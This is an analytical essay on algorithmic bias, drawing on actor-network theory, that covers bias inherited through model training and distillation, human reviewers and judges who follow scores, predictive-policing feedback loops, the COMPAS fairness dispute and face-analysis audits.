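Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid harmful answers. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the safety-trained version. They asked each model directly how far it agreed with statements such as that "black" goes with "revolver" and "white" with "wallet". Agreement was 49.6 per cent in the base model and 8.13 per cent in the safety-trained model. They also tested the association indirectly by having each model match the words itself. An unbiased model would match "black" with the negative word about half the time. The base model did so 64.1 per cent of the time and the safety-trained model 91.4 per cent.

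Sun and colleagues suggest that the trained model processes "black" and "white" as colours, which doesn't activate what it has learned about race. When they inserted internal values from a text clearly about race into the smaller Llama 3 8B, its indirect bias fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. This supports their explanation, but it also makes it less clear what the test measures. When they replaced the colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the large model scored only 38.5 per cent. Part of the 91.4 per cent may reflect how English uses the colour, as in "a black mood", rather than a judgement about people. Recruitment software processes names far more often than the word "black" without context.

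The rise does not appear everywhere either. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) describes two small Llama 3.2 models in which openly expressed bias declined as safety training went on, while indirect bias stayed about the same. Larger models may also have this problem. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) cites research by Zhao and colleagues, who found that explicit bias falls and implicit bias grows as models get bigger. In all three cases, a company that tested only with direct questions would have overestimated how fair its inherited model was.

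### Copying a model into a smaller one

A company that finds a large model too expensive to run can use distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the answers of the larger "teacher". *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that models distilled from a teacher trained to reason step by step gave stereotyped answers to 10.50 per cent of ordinary prompts, compared with 4.91 per cent for models trained to follow instructions. On another kind of prompt, the figures were 8.75 and 1.82 per cent. Toxic language rose much less, from 17.72 to 20.28 per cent on ordinary prompts, so a check for toxicity could easily have missed the change. The students may have picked up stereotypes from the teacher or lost some of their earlier safety training, but this comparison cannot separate the two causes.

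Distillation can increase bias even when it is meant to reduce it. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (2026) reports results for many distilled versions of two models that respond to speech. For one model, 86.3 per cent of the distilled versions scored worse for gender bias than the original; for the other, 83.8 per cent did. The best versions scored better than the originals, but a team that trained a single version and released it untested would probably have made its product more biased.

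A student can also differ from its teacher in ways that ordinary tests miss. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) studied models that use shortcuts, such as recognising a waterbird by the water behind it, and measured how far their performance dropped on examples where the shortcut fails. Performance generally dropped more for students than for their teachers, and a better teacher did not always help. For one very small student, moving to a larger teacher widened the drop from 6.5 to 8.1 points. The teacher's resistance to shortcuts carried over best when the two models were of similar size. A hiring model that treats career breaks as a sign of low ability uses the same kind of shortcut, though not all the shortcuts studied were social biases.

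Some traits can pass from a teacher model to a student model through data unrelated to those traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarises an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher model instructed to love cats answered questions on other subjects. A student trained on those answers also came to favour cats. The effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same original model. If a prejudice passed on in the same way, a careful reader of the training data would not find it.

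### When the component does not matter

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, found no reliable transfer of bias from a component to the systems built with it. They studied CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures with text and is often built into larger systems. They chose ten of 29 CLIP versions that were about equally accurate but differed in bias. They connected each one to the same language model, Phi-3, and trained only the small network between the two. The finished systems answered questions about photographs and wrote captions.

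The researchers then checked whether the more biased versions of CLIP had produced the more biased systems. They calculated 28 correlations, using different measures of bias by gender, skin tone and ethnicity. None was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61. A version of CLIP that worked better on pictures of lighter-skinned people did not necessarily lead to a system with the same bias. With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link, though its results count against a strong and consistent one.

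Ramos and colleagues think the shared language model, Phi-3, explains the result. Every version of CLIP had to be translated into a form Phi-3 could use, and in the process the versions became almost interchangeable. Their average similarity rose from 0.940 to 0.994, where 1 means identical. The finished systems could still be unfair. If Phi-3 or the shared training examples introduced a bias, all ten systems would have it, and comparing versions of CLIP would not reveal it. Connecting one version of CLIP to several language models would be one way to check.

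The result is easier to reconcile with the studies of language models if the bias a system inherits depends on how much later training changes the component. Ramos and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang and Russakovsky, who found that a vision model's original bias affected its later behaviour only when the new training data were scarce or themselves biased. Sivakumar and colleagues also adapted models by prompting, which leaves the network's parameters unchanged, and the bias patterns before and after correlated at 0.94 or more for gender. An engineer who reuses a component therefore cannot tell from its bias score alone how biased her product will be, and has to test the product.

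### The cost of going back

Because stereotypes form so early, Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers have to intervene during pre-training to reduce them effectively. For a finished model, this would mean repeating pre-training, and the result might not be better, since changing the text had uneven effects. Few organisations that use a base model could afford to try, and many could not do it even if they had the money. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, point out that developers often do not release the data and methods behind a distilled model, so nobody else can correct the process and repeat it. In Callon's terms, outsiders cannot return to the point when other choices were still possible.

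Researchers have therefore looked for repairs that keep the original choice. Shubham and colleagues adjust a finished model using pairs of good and bad answers, and use a substitute dataset to keep its other abilities from changing. In one set of small models, this raised an ethical judgement score by 5 to 9 per cent and made the models at most 1.56 per cent worse at predicting text. They tested the method on ethics and truthfulness, so it is still unknown whether it works for social bias.

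Inheritance can also make bias easier to correct. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that corrections developed for the base versions of Llama and Mistral also made the instruction-trained versions much less biased when loaded into them. One correction could therefore work for many models derived from the same base model. Somebody would still have to install it in each product, and the 1,000 products in the earlier example may have hundreds of owners.

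The easiest way to try to reduce bias in a finished model is to give it an instruction. Sivakumar and colleagues told Llama 3 8B that most flutists are men and most drummers are women, among other reversed stereotypes, and its average gap fell from 27.79 to 9.33 per cent. But when they used a stronger version that said "all" instead of "most", Falcon 40B's pattern of bias remained closely tied to the original. None of the instructions they tried worked for every model and task.

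### Labels on the box

Computer scientists have also tried to keep components open to question by documenting them. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic parts. A datasheet records why people made the dataset, how they collected and labelled it, and which uses they advise against. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and report its performance separately for different groups.

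Developers fill in these documents selectively. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Most of the frequently downloaded models had a card. Developers completed the training section most consistently, while the sections on limitations and evaluation, where an engineer would look for a known bias, were among the most neglected. There is less evidence on whether anyone reads the cards. When Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 models without them, downloads rose moderately. This suggests that some users look at a card before choosing a model, but it does not show that they act on its warnings.

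Even very full documentation has limits. The developers of OLMo 3 publish its training data, so Gadhia and colleagues were able to search the examples used in the first stage of post-training for the source of the shift towards women. Words for women were only 7.7 per cent more common than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Readers of a datasheet that accurately reported both figures would not have predicted the model's behaviour. Yahia and colleagues found a more mundane problem with the equally open OLMo 2, where the main published version of one model did not match the saved copy it was supposed to come from.

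Both discoveries depended on the developers' openness, and nobody could have made them with a model whose history is secret. Documentation makes it easier to ask questions but gives people little reason to ask them. Even if a datasheet for UCI Adult had stated on its first line that the data were for demonstrating a visualisation program, a researcher whose reviewers expected results on Adult would still have used the dataset. Högberg and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to describe the limits of a reference dataset or to compare the effects of making it differently. If journals and conferences asked for such a comparison, researchers would have a reason to examine a dataset before building on it.

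## What happens when a system meets its users

When a court buys software to score defendants, clerks have to enter each defendant's record, defendants may have to fill in a questionnaire, and judges have to decide what a score means for bail. In ANT terms, deployment is a further round of translation, because staff, records, rules and the people judged must take up roles that the designers imagined. Any of them may act differently, as the scallop larvae did. A model can therefore pass every fairness test and still have biased effects in use, though users can sometimes correct a model that would have failed those tests.

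### Scripts

The sociologist Madeleine Akrich gave ANT the term "script" for the assumptions about users and their setting that designers build into an object. In *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992), she argues that much of an innovator's work is "inscribing" a prediction about the world in a new object. Akrich writes that designers give their imagined users "specific tastes, competences, motives" and also expect morality, science and the economy to develop in particular ways. Real users are then told through notices, contracts and advice how to fit the imagined role.

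Madeleine Akrich's cases included lamps and generators that French engineers designed for a development project in West Africa. The equipment failed when it arrived. As Selbst, boyd and colleagues recount in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), the engineers had different electrical standards in mind and had not considered how villagers might share a generator, or how people would meter and pay for electricity.

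The designers of a risk score imagine a judge who reads the score, gives it some weight and treats defendants with equal scores alike. A real judge can follow this script, heed the score for only some defendants, or ignore it entirely.

### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues argue that researchers fall into five traps when they treat fairness as a property of a model alone. They draw on Akrich, Callon, Latour and Law, and on the social construction of technology, a separate approach that focuses on human groups. They support their case with argument and examples, not new measurements.

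A fairness analysis falls into the framing trap when it leaves out part of the system that has to be fair. Suppose a tool assesses 100 Black and 100 White defendants with similar records and recommends releasing 60 from each group. The judge accepts every recommendation to release a White defendant but rejects a quarter of those for Black defendants, so 60 White and 45 Black defendants are released. The tool recommends release at the same rate for both groups, but the court's release rates differ by 15 percentage points. If the judge had rejected a quarter of the recommendations in both groups, the court's rates would also have been equal.

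Programmers value code that works anywhere, which leads them into the portability trap of moving a model to a setting where its assumptions do not hold. An employer who wrongly rejects an applicant ends that person's chances, while wrongly accepting one wastes only an interview. In court, a false prediction of danger can keep someone in jail. A model that equalises one kind of error between groups may therefore be fair enough in one setting and miss the main harm in the other, which is one way emergent bias arises. Selbst and colleagues add that a new context will always disrupt a script. This is too strong, since two courts may not differ in any way that matters, but someone has to check whether they do.

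Those who fall into the formalism trap expect a formula to capture everything people mean by fairness. American law forbids firing someone because of race but may allow the same dismissal for another reason. A formula that counts only outcomes gives the same result for both. Formulas can also conflict, as they did in the dispute over the COMPAS risk score.

Developers fall into the ripple effect trap when they forget that a new tool changes the people around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resent a private company's influence on their work. Defendants may lie when a questionnaire asks how many of their friends the police have arrested, and a model built on honest answers will then score them inaccurately. Courts may also start to care more about dangerousness, which they now have a number for, than about rehabilitation.

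Finally, designers who fall into the solutionism trap assume that the answer must be technical. A court that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release those charged with non-violent offences by default, without scoring anyone.

Selbst and colleagues advise designers to consider the traps in reverse order, starting with whether to build anything. They accept that nobody can model a whole society, but suggest that designers include at least one social element in whatever they test. If the tool gives advice, the obvious element to include is the person who receives it.

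### Judges who see a score

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports preliminary results from a field experiment on the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that estimates whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. The researchers gave a judge the assessment in some cases but not others. It had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky, which widened an existing gap. It did not substantially change racial differences.

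The review *Man and machine* (2026) describes another trial, in which judges followed the same tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. That figure does not show how much the tool influenced them. If judges would have made the recommended decision in 68 per cent of cases without the tool, it may have changed very few decisions. Measuring its influence requires a comparison with cases in which the judge did not see its recommendation.

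Small average effects can also hide selective use. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Kentucky introduced a risk tool to reform bail, but judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar White ones. Racial disparities in release grew, and the total number of releases did not rise. In Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect also departed from a tool's advice, but they allowed for its limitations and reduced its disparity between Black and White children.

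A ban on overriding the tool might therefore have helped in Kentucky and done harm in Pennsylvania. Whether an override helps depends on the reason for it. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a weak predictor of whether a defendant will misbehave before trial.

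### Reviewers who follow biased advice

Employers often have a person review hiring software's recommendations, and guidance on AI encourages this. The arrangement has its own script, in which the reviewer notices and corrects bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), which does not use ANT, Wilson, Sim and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether reviewers do this.

The researchers recruited participants online in the United States and analysed 1,526 rounds of résumé screening by 528 people. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates. The candidates were all fictitious men whose names and club memberships indicated their race. Four were qualified, of whom two were White and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which a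 participant chose him. In every remaining round, the participant had therefore chosen two candidates from one group and one from the other.

Participants received no advice in the first round. In the other three, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of three real language models. The table gives the results for eight high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst.

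| Advice | Advice favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9.3% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and corrected only about a tenth of the severe bias. Distrusting the advice only partly protected them from its bias. People who rated the advice as poor were still 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when it severely favoured the other group. Those who called the advice unimportant shifted their choices by an average of only 4 points when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3 points when it contradicted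 them. Wilson and colleagues think familiar prejudices are easier to notice, in which case reviewers may miss biases peculiar to the model.

Participants who took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the screening were about 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. This was a trend, and none of the separate comparisons behind it was statistically significant.

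Advice was unusually easy to follow in this experiment because the four qualified résumés were about equally good, so a participant in a hurry could reasonably use a recommendation to choose among them. Few real shortlists are so even, and experienced recruiters might resist recommendations more. The judge's decisions in the field experiment barely changed, but the two studies differed in too many ways to tell whether experience was the reason.

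### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Users also create records, and developers may train the next version of a system on them. This can create a feedback loop, in which the system's outputs change the data it later learns from. Using the system causes this change, whereas data drift can happen even if nobody uses the system.

Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal amounts of crime. Police records contain 60 incidents from North and 40 from South, perhaps because officers used to spend more time in North. A program now sends every patrol to the district with more records, and officers record only what they see. The next 100 recorded incidents all come from North, raising its share of the records from 60 to 80 per cent (160 of 200). After 900 new incidents, its share would be 96 per cent. All the recorded crimes happened, but the records don't show that South has just as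 much crime, because no officers are there to see it.

In 2016 the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac tested the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime predictions to police, on drug crimes recorded in Oakland, California. Isaac describes the study in *Human in the Loop* (2018). They used a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived, and found that drug use was widespread across the city. The algorithm, however, would have concentrated patrols in poorer, mostly non-White neighbourhoods. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents.

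Lum and Isaac then simulated the loop by giving patrols a 20 per cent chance each day of discovering extra crime in the places they targeted. The algorithm's predictions for those places rose further above the rest. Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Isaac replied that the health survey made drug crime a useful test, and that a PredPol lobbyist had included it in a sales pitch to San Francisco's police. In any case, the loop does not depend on where drug users live. HRDAG, the research group where Lum worked, explains in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that selective patrols would make even representative records unrepresentative.

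### Balls in an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback mathematically as an urn with a red ball for each incident recorded in one district and a black ball for each incident recorded in the other. Every day somebody draws a ball, puts it back and sends an officer to the matching district. If the officer sees a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. Each district's chance of a patrol is therefore proportional to its recorded incidents, a less extreme rule than always choosing the district with more.

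If the districts have equal crime, the long-run share of red balls follows a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers. With 60 red and 40 black balls at the start, the share averages 60 per cent and falls between about 50 and 69 per cent in 95 per cent of cases, so the old imbalance tends to persist without growing. The table compares this rule with two others for the same districts.

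| Where patrols go | Average records after 100 more incidents (North–South) | North's share |
|---|---|---|
| Always to the district with more records | 160–40 | 80% |
| At random, in proportion to the records | 120–80 | 60% |
| Equally often to both | 110–90 | 55% |

Unequal crime rates make the urn's behaviour much worse. Write *a* and *b* for the numbers of red and black balls, and *p* and *q* for the chances that an officer sees a crime in each district. The chance that the next new ball is red is

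*ap* ÷ (*ap* + *bq*).

If *p* is 10 per cent and *q* is 11 per cent, the black share eventually approaches 100 per cent. Similarly, if one savings account pays 10 per cent interest and another pays 11 per cent, the second will eventually hold nearly all the money. A slight difference in crime therefore sends almost every patrol to one district.

Residents also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby. If these reports match the true crime rates and count as much as the officers' discoveries, then by Ensign and colleagues' formula the district with slightly more crime would get 53.6 per cent of patrols, close to its 52.4 per cent share of crime. But when they simulated PredPol's own algorithm, it remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

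### Later evidence from police forces

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas in their division, picked by either an algorithm or a human analyst, with the choice between the two made at random. The proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. There were roughly twice as many arrests in the target areas on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm had also picked places with more crime.

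The trial used reports of burglary and car crime, which depend less on patrols than drug arrests do. In the trial, the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts' choices did, but the study could not show whether both were biased. A feedback loop that built up over months would have affected both the algorithm's days and the analysts' days. The Markup (2021), a news outlet, notes that PredPol's founders were behind the study. When The Markup examined predictions the company had delivered to police, it found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not.

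More recent work suggests that feedback loops can also arise without AI. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. Hot-spot policing, which uses simple statistics to find high-crime areas, also produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing over the period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some simulations the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias has to be checked in each city.

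Relying on victims' reports can create the opposite problem. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which districts where victims seldom reported crime got fewer predicted hot spots than their crime levels warranted. Residents there would have had too little protection.

### What the urn leaves out

Ensign and colleagues found the runaway feedback loop with algebra and did not need ANT. *FairSense* (2025) also studies feedback, by simulating how a system and its surroundings affect each other over time, and uses predictive policing as an example. Wilson and colleagues needed an experiment to measure how closely people follow biased advice, because ANT's method of tracing connections could not have produced their percentages.

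ANT is more useful for deciding what such a model should include. In the urn model, the officer always goes to the district shown on the drawn ball. In Los Angeles, officers could choose how much spare time to spend in the target areas, and they logged their visits on their car computers. A researcher who rode along might find officers skipping the areas, or logging a visit and driving on. The feedback loop through the software would then be weaker than in the urn model, though officers' own habits could sustain a separate loop.

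The urn model also treats residents' reports as independent of policing. Isaac cites research by Desmond and colleagues, who estimated that Milwaukee's minority neighbourhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. A researcher using ANT would have reason to look for such a drop in reporting, because the system depends on residents to act as informants. Desmond and colleagues, however, found it by analysing call records statistically.

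Remedies also have scripts. Ensign and colleagues propose that the program ignore a larger share of the incidents that officers discover in heavily patrolled districts. If officers spend 90 per cent of their time in North and 10 per cent in South, the program ignores 90 per cent of the incidents they find in North and 10 per cent of those in South. If crime is equal in both districts, each then adds the same number of records on average, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. The remedy fails if every patrol goes to North, because the program would ignore everything found there and still have no records from South.

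In simulations, this correction brought patrols close to the true crime rates. To use it, a police department would have to keep some patrols in the district with fewer records and let the software discard nine in ten of the crimes its officers found in the other district. Fieldwork could show whether commanders would accept that, and whether officers would keep recording incidents they knew the program would probably discard.

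## How outsiders reopen a settled system

Fieldwork of this kind needs permission, which police forces, courts and software companies can refuse. Outsiders more often learn how a system works when somebody disputes its results. The people defending it then have to bring forward the evidence and supporters they rely on, which nobody had reason to mention while the system ran smoothly.

### Why ANT studies controversies

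In *Science in Action*, Latour follows an imagined sceptic who doubts a sentence in a scientific paper. The paper's author points to earlier papers, then to a graph, then to the instrument that drew the graph, and finally to the piece of guinea-pig gut attached to it. A reader who believed the sentence would have seen none of this. Disagreeing also gets harder at every step, until a sceptic who still isn't satisfied needs a laboratory of his own.

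Researchers using ANT therefore try to study an arrangement before it becomes a black box, or when somebody reopens it. Jaton and Vinck (2022), in *Politicizing algorithms by other means*, repeat Latour's example of the sea walls protecting New Orleans. Engineers had settled the walls' shape as a routine technical matter. After Hurricane Katrina, their shape became a public issue, and then part of an argument about whether the American government could protect its citizens.

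People can only dispute what they notice, so studying controversies reveals some biased systems more readily than others. A job applicant whom a program ranks too low for an interview, for example, may never learn that the program exists. A collection of controversies is therefore a poor guide to how common biased systems are.

### Two meanings of a fair risk score

The best-known controversy over a biased algorithm began in May 2016, when journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, argued in *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) that a program called COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe (now called equivant), kept the exact calculations secret. ProPublica reported that the day before publication, the company disclosed the basics of its formula, which included education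 and employment.

ProPublica's journalists were able to analyse COMPAS without its formula. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they got the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, then matched them by name and date of birth to about 80,000 criminal records. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong. The journalists counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's own guide, supervision agencies paid more attention to such scores.

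| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Had a higher-risk score and went on to reoffend | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation of racial bias on the first two rows. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected the accusation. Its defence relied on comparisons like the third row, where a higher-risk score means much the same for both groups.

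Each side carried out what Callon would call a translation of fairness, though neither used ANT. ProPublica asked how many of the people who did not reoffend had been marked as risky by the software. The company asked how far an official could trust a score when reading it before anyone knows what the defendant will do. Each side could claim to speak for people whom an unfair score would harm, and each defined "fair" as a number that supported its case.

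### Why the two sides could both be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a statistical paper, showed that the two sides' numbers are linked by an equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk.

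The equation follows from counting people. Out of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly labels *pN*(1 − FNR) of them high risk. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,200 people, but half of group A reoffends and 30 per cent of group B does.

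| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| Reoffend, with a high-risk label | 390 | 234 |
| Everyone with a high-risk label | 650 | 390 |
| Do not reoffend, but have a high-risk label | 260 | 156 |
| False positive rate | 260 ÷ 600 ≈ 43% | 156 ÷ 840 ≈ 19% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool identifies the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people in group A who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labelled high risk as those in the other group. In the Broward data, the base rates of reoffending were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants, so some gap of this kind was unavoidable.

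A court could close the gap in false positive rates, but this would create another gap. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 19 per cent with the same PPV, the tool would have to miss 72 per cent of the group's reoffenders instead of 35. Chouldechova estimated that in Broward County the share of Black reoffenders missed would have to rise to about 70 per cent. If the court instead made both error rates equal across the groups, a high-risk label would be right 78 per cent of the time in group A and 60 per cent in group B. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the best choice. The court could do this by setting a different cut-off for each group, but then two defendants with the same score could get different labels because of their race.

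It is mathematically impossible for an imperfect tool of any practical use to equalise all three quantities when base rates differ, but the proof doesn't determine which one to give up. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the choice depends on what a court does with the label. False positives do the most harm if a high score leads to jail, while false negatives do the most harm if it leads to help with housing or addiction. Judges also use scores differently, so equal error rates would not guarantee equal treatment.

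The equation also does not explain why the base rates differ. ProPublica counted arrests, but American police solve only some crimes. Chouldechova cites rates of 46 per cent for violent crimes and 19.4 per cent for property crimes. Suppose 40 per cent of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 90 per cent of the reoffenders in one group and 60 per cent in the other. The records would show base rates of 36 and 24 per cent, although both groups reoffended at the same rate.

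Differences in criminal records explain part of the gap in Broward County. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a high-risk score. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. The adjustment cannot show how much of the differences in criminal records came from policing.

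### An error that both sides missed

ProPublica published its data, which became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Three years later an economist plotted the cases by date and found a mistake, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) describes. The journalists had meant to include only people they could follow for two years. They correctly left out people assessed after 1 April 2014 who had not reoffended, but mistakenly kept 998 who had reoffended.

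Removing these 998 people lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The false positive rates stay the same because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The company's preferred measure, the share of higher-risk labels that proved right, falls from 63 to 55 per cent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 per cent for White defendants.

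Northpointe and its academic defenders had used the same files in their replies and missed the error. The two sides argued about the software but treated the data as settled. Other researchers then tested new methods on the same files, so the dispute that reopened the black box of the software also helped to turn the data into a black box.

### Testing faces that earlier tests left out

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that labels a face as male or female. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one existing test set and 86.2 per cent of another. If darker-skinned women are 5 per cent of a test set and the software mislabels a third of them, these mistakes add less than 2 percentage points to its overall error rate.

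Buolamwini and Gebru made their own test set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They graded skin tone on a scale that dermatologists use, and tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. All three did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8 to 34.7 per cent, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

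All three companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested these versions on the same photographs. It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
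| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The new test set worked rather like an obligatory passage point. A company that wanted to call its product accurate now had to do well on faces that earlier tests had mostly left out. The contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that public criticism made a difference, but five companies are too few to prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have been improving too. The three named companies also knew which photographs critics would use, and their products may have improved less on other faces.

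These figures describe products from 2017 and 2018. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its feature for predicting gender. Recent official tests have concentrated on a different task, matching one photograph of a person with another. In tests made public in December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory found that, at some settings, police face-search software produced more false matches for Black and Asian people than for White people. This result does not show whether software that labels people as male or female still has the gap that Buolamwini and Gebru measured.

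### Too thin to argue over

The disputes over COMPAS and face analysis were mostly about error rates. Jaton and Vinck, who build on Latour's political writings, think people have little else to argue about because they describe algorithms in too little detail. Textbooks define an algorithm as a procedure that turns inputs into outputs to solve a problem. This definition leads people to ask how well the procedure works, but not who chose the problem or who produced the correct answers.

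Jaton and Vinck argue that public debate moves straight from worry to regulation, skipping a stage of open confrontation in which people work out who their allies and opponents are. Bias is hard to fight because every learning system needs some kind of bias, and technology companies are hard to fight because nearly everyone uses their products. Demanding fairness is also hard, since researchers have more than twenty competing definitions of it. Jaton and Vinck expected little from either a stalled American bill or the European Union's proposed AI Act, which they criticised for relying on companies to assess themselves. The AI Act became law in 2024, so the lack of confrontation did not prevent regulation, though it may have weakened it.

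To remedy this, they propose that historians and ethnographers describe what the textbook definition leaves out. They include extracts from the diary Jaton kept while working on the saliency project. The team had about 1,000 euros to pay some 300 online workers to mark what stood out in 800 photographs, so the tasks had to be short. One researcher wrote a program to detect automated workers and avoid paying them. Jaton and a doctoral student then spent a month turning the workers' marks into reference images.

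The team expected the finished algorithm to beat its rivals on the new data because they had built it from that data, and it did. According to the diary, the reviewers rejected the paper because the team had compared the algorithms only on their own dataset. The doctoral student complained that reviewers rewarded high scores on badly chosen problems.

So an ethnographer can identify people with something specific to argue about. Workers could demand better pay for labelling, and doctoral students could ask conferences to judge the choice of problem as well as the score. Technology firms sponsor these conferences and can use the published results, which gives both groups an opponent. But nobody in the diary starts such a campaign. The COMPAS dispute had clear opponents from the beginning, and a few percentages were enough to start it, so thin descriptions may limit what people argue about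 but don't prevent a confrontation.

### A test that anyone could repeat

Twitter's photo-cropping software relied on a saliency model, the kind of algorithm Jaton's team was building. In September 2020 a user posted two tall images, each with Barack Obama's face at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other. The software cropped out Obama both times. Other users repeated the test with their own pictures, including some of characters from *The Simpsons*. Twitter later dropped the algorithm and said it had been wrong to let any algorithm decide how to crop a photograph.

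Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, uses this case to argue that people make AI incidents rather than simply finding them. He draws on the feminist scholar Sara Ahmed, who describes how people disrupt a social situation to expose a harm, and borrows Latour's term "inscription" for a record that can carry evidence from one place to another. An incident becomes "networked trouble" when users and journalists spread it online. In this case, the first user found a format that others could copy, and the screenshots still made sense in a newspaper. Shaffer Shane suggests treating the algorithm as a participant in the protest, because its behaviour supplied the evidence.

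The tweets blamed the algorithm, not the arrangement of people, data and software around it. Shaffer Shane thinks this simplicity strengthened the case for removing it, though Jaton and Vinck call for thicker descriptions. The better approach may depend on the remedy. A simple accusation can be enough when a company only has to delete a feature. It would have been less useful against the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because somebody first had to work out that the fault lay in using cost as the target.

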